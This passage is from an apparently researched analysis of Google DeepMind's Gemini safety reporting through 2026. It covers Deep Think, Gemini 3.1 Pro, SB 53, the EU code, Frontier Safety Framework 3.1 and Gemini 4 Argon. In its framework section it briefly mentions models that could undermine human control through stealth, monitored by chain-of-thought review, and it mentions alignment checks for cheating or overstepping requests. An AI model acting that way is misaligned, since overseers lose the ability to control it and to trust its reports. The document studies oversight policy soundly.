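| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The cards, at least, seem to have become routine. Google DeepMind published one, the *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026), even for a cheap model for translating and sorting text. But none of the five Gemini 3 cards in the table mentions outside testing.

Google also seems to have dropped the long technical report. Google DeepMind promised one for each model family in its 2025 *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card, but none of those five cards links to one for Gemini 3.

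Google had a good reason not to repeat every test on Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model built on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argued that Flash was unlikely to reach a CCL because it was less capable than Pro, which had reached none. This reasoning works better for what a model can do than for how often it deceives people or obeys a harmful order, and the same was true of the outside tests of an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro.

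### The Deep Think upgrade

In November, Google had held back Gemini 3's Deep Think mode to allow more time for safety testing. In February 2026, it released a much stronger version to subscribers on its AI Ultra plan and to selected researchers and businesses, but published no safety results with it. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score.

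Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the safety document, and wrote that it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He also worried that disclosure would look like a mistake if companies were criticized for the risks they disclosed while those that disclosed nothing escaped criticism.

Google corrected its first statement about the release. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google now said that the upgrade did not technically trigger the Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had done extra safety testing anyway and would share it shortly. Mowshowitz was glad about the testing but called the claim that it wasn't required, and the delay in sharing it, "unacceptable".

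Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had overlooked the main issue. Deep Think gets better answers by using more computing power on each question, and Brown argued that anyone can do something similar with an ordinary model by building software that runs it many times. On this view, the dangerous abilities were already available when Gemini 3 Pro came out. He wanted companies to test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per task. If they all did that, releasing a mode like Deep Think would change little.

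Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an ordinary model solves a hacking problem in 5% of attempts, at $10 each, and a slower mode solves it in 30% of attempts, at $100 each. Per attempt, the slower mode looks six times as dangerous. But an attacker with $100 could make ten cheap attempts, with a 40% chance that at least one works, or one expensive attempt with a 30% chance. With $1,000, both methods succeed more than 95% of the time. A test that gives each model one attempt would miss all of this. (The calculation does assume that the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is easier in hacking than in biology.)

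Mowshowitz accepted much of this but drew a stricter conclusion. He argued that if outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, and if they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 well on one question is itself difficult, so a company that sells the finished product is giving attackers something new.

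The upgrade was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google had not yet released or documented. The argument had rested partly on the wrong assumption, which people shared at the time, that the upgrade was Gemini 3 Pro with better software around it. This makes Brown's defense much weaker in this case, because running Gemini 3 Pro more often could not have given outsiders the part of the improvement that came from the new model.

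### Gemini 3.1 Pro: two pages of results

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, shortly after the Deep Think upgrade. The card gives only the month, but a tracking code in one of its links records a visit to Google's site on 19 February, so Google can't have finished this version of the file before launch day.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) finally contained the Deep Think results. Google ran a full set of severe-risk tests, mostly in Deep Think mode, and summarized them in a table less than two pages long. It found that the model reached no CCL and, like Gemini 3 Pro, passed only the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

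The cyberattack result largely supports Brown's way of measuring. When Google accounted for the cost of computing, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computing, Deep Think did not seem to make the model better at hacking. So the upgrade probably added little risk of cyberattacks, but Google's customers had it before anyone outside the company could know that.

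Google gave some useful figures for AI research. On one task, the model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google gave no figures for weapons, writing only that the model could provide "highly accurate and actionable information" but that its instructions for critical stages were not novel or complete enough to reach the CCL. Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for methods and safeguards.

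Mowshowitz thought the summary was "way better than nothing" but "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be the best in the world, and he feared it would set a poor precedent. He was a little unfair about the contents, since he wrote that the model had reached several alert thresholds when Google had reported only one. But his main complaint is fair, because an old report that explains how a test works can't show how a new model did on it, and the new card gives no scores for weapons.

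### What the law now requires

By the time of the Deep Think upgrade, Google's duty to publish came from law as well as from its promises. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

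They also have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The European Union's rules work differently. Its AI Act is binding, and the code of practice that Google signed is one way for a company to show that it complies. Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of its riskiest models before putting the model on the European market. The company publishes only a summary, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

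The code is stricter than SB 53 about outside testing. It requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The requirement doesn't apply if the model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if the company has made reasonable efforts and still can't find an evaluator.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU code |
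|---|---|---|---|
| When results are due | No deadline | In public, by the day of deployment | To the AI Office, before the model goes on the market |
| What counts as release | Not defined | Letting outsiders use the model, unless they are mainly developing or evaluating it | Placing the model on the EU market |
| Outside testers | Explain "how, if at all," they take part | Disclose how far they took part | Use them, with two exceptions |
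| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both sets of rules also require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody could soon die or be badly hurt. It must also send the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

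SB 53 closes the two gaps that mattered most in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law counts an "experimental" model that anyone can use in a browser as deployed, and it requires the report on the day of deployment rather than 22 days later. The British lawmakers' demand that companies name their testers remains unmet, because the law does not require it. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which Gemini models the law covers, because Google does not publish how much computing it uses in training.

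The Deep Think upgrade came out weeks after SB 53 took effect. If Gemini 3.1 Pro counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model, Google arguably had to publish a report when it first let subscribers use the model through Deep Think. Calvin's group helped sponsor the law, but in the remarks Mowshowitz quoted, he did not accuse Google of breaking it. Any such case would be difficult to make because, under the law, each company explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need new disclosures.

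### Version 3.1 of the framework

Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, explains when a modified model needs a new full assessment. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version gets another one only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google treats models as versions of one another if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

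This is a sensible way to avoid repeating months of work after every small update. But the second condition is weak because it lets Google skip the full tests on a much stronger version if Google already believes that version is safe. Google may run lighter tests to check, but it doesn't have to.

Version 3.1 also defines deployment, as the lawmakers had asked. An external deployment is any release to people or organisations outside Google, even a small private one. Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk. The March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as an external deployment. But the framework still contains no promise to publish results for each model.

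The main new idea in version 3.1 is the Tracked Capability Level, or TCL. A model at a TCL is less capable than one at a CCL but could still cause harm that is "significant but not severe". Google does not say what separates significant harm from severe harm. A model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal body has to accept the result before release. The model does not need the full safety case required at a CCL.

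Google has set two TCLs so far. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and a model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. The second TCL replaces the two "illustrative" misalignment levels in version 3.0, which had no conditions attached. If a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If the risk is too high without safeguards, Google will add them, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

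That is a real improvement on misalignment, but Google can still accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Researchers are still much better at measuring a model's abilities than its tendencies.

Version 3.1 also raises the recommended protection against theft for models that reach a CCL for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The new standard, Security Level 2+, builds on the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND by adding defenses against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. These include background checks, staff who look for insider threats, checks for tampering with training data, and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders.

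Google does not have to meet that standard even when a model reaches a CCL. It can decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches the security around other companies' models with similar abilities. It can also accept weaker safeguards against misuse, on the grounds that Gemini adds little risk if an equally capable rival has few protections. That is reasonable for one company deciding alone, since a criminal who can't use Gemini will use the rival instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

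### When are old test results good enough?

Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for its next two Flash models, except on cyberattacks, where it ran new tests and found both models below the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) states that the model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to severe risks. The phrase closely follows the first condition in version 3.1 of the framework.

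This argument was weaker than the one for Gemini 3 Flash, because the new models were no longer simply less capable than the model Google had tested. Google called 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model", but 3.5 Flash beat it on most of the coding and office-work tests in the card.

The gap was wider by July, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reported that the new model scored 49% on a test of long software projects, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, it scored 63.9% against 42.6%. The AI research CCLs partly concern machine-learning engineering, so a score 50% higher on such a test looks like a material increase. Google wrote that its assessments had found no material increase in the areas the framework covers, but it published no new results for AI research to support that.

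Even so, Google was probably right about AI research. In August it ran new tests on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had built on 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind found that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a research project without human help. The model remained below the alert threshold.

Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the alert threshold for the weapons CCL. Google had said that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not reach that threshold. Some expert testers got accurate and actionable information from Gemini 3.7 Flash for every stage of both attack scenarios they tried. Google still judged the model to be below the CCL because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get some of the details.

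A month earlier, Google had released 3.6 Flash without new weapons tests, relying instead on 3.1 Pro's results. It said only that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach a CCL, and did not mention the alert threshold. Without those tests, readers can't tell whether 3.6 Flash had also passed that threshold or whether the ability first appeared in 3.7 Flash. Google did strengthen 3.6 Flash's safeguards against weapons and cyberattack misuse, which would have reduced the risk in either case.

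The 3.7 Flash card's account of the new TCL for weapons is also hard to follow. A TCL is meant to be a lower bar than a CCL, and Google describes alert thresholds as only "marginally" below the CCL. Yet Google found that the model had passed the alert threshold for the CCL but had not reached the TCL. Google said the model fell short of the TCL because it lacked the depth needed to complete "priority harm journeys", but in the next row it reported that some experts had got useful information across the "full harm journey".

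Given what a TCL is, a reader would reasonably expect a model to reach the lower threshold first. The card does not explain why this one didn't, though there may be a good reason. The two rows could refer to different scenarios, or the first could describe the model on its own and the second the model with an expert guiding it.

Google linked the 3.7 Flash card to a full FSF report, which it had not provided for 3.1 Pro. Google said in *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* that the model would immediately start running Gemini Spark, an assistant that works around the clock on users' behalf in more than 160 countries.

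### Gemini 4

Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that would be "rolling out soon". Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the first users were a small group of cybersecurity partners. They got a version without the usual restrictions on hacking, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

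Giving defenders early access makes sense if a model is good at finding flaws, because they can fix some of those flaws before attackers get the same tool. The early release also gave outsiders the least restricted version of the model before Google published its full safety report in October. Version 3.1 of the framework allows small private releases like this if an internal body accepts the risk.

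The launch post followed on 13 October, according to *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), a check of Google's performance claims by the automated site The Stochastic Parrot. Google published a separate safety post the same day, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). When Gemini 3 Pro launched, safety had been a short section near the end of the main announcement.

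Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report. The section on weapons grew from four pages to twelve, and the section on cyberattacks grew from three to seven. Fifteen pages of the new report cover manipulation.

Several of the new sections cover subjects that Google had left out or barely touched in November 2025:

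- eight pages on whether the safeguards against misuse work, including how well they resist jailbreaks
- an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Google's own research, which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" but some automation of individual parts
- a section on monitoring the model and preventing it from doing harm
- an assessment of the model's alignment, including whether it cheats or goes beyond what people asked it to do

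The report also has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Its title resembles that of the EU code's "Safety and Security" chapter, and SB 53 was also in force by then, so the new laws may explain part of the change. Google also had more to explain, since Gemini 4 was a new generation and 3.7 Flash had already set off two alerts.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon fifteen days after the Argon launch. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it "our strongest model" and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" and ability to work on long tasks. Under version 3.1, Google would need a full new assessment for Carbon if it counts as a new frontier model. If it counts as a version of Argon, the answer depends on whether Google thinks the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Gemini models have passed an alert threshold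 most often in hacking, so better cybersecurity skills are a strong reason to run the tests again.
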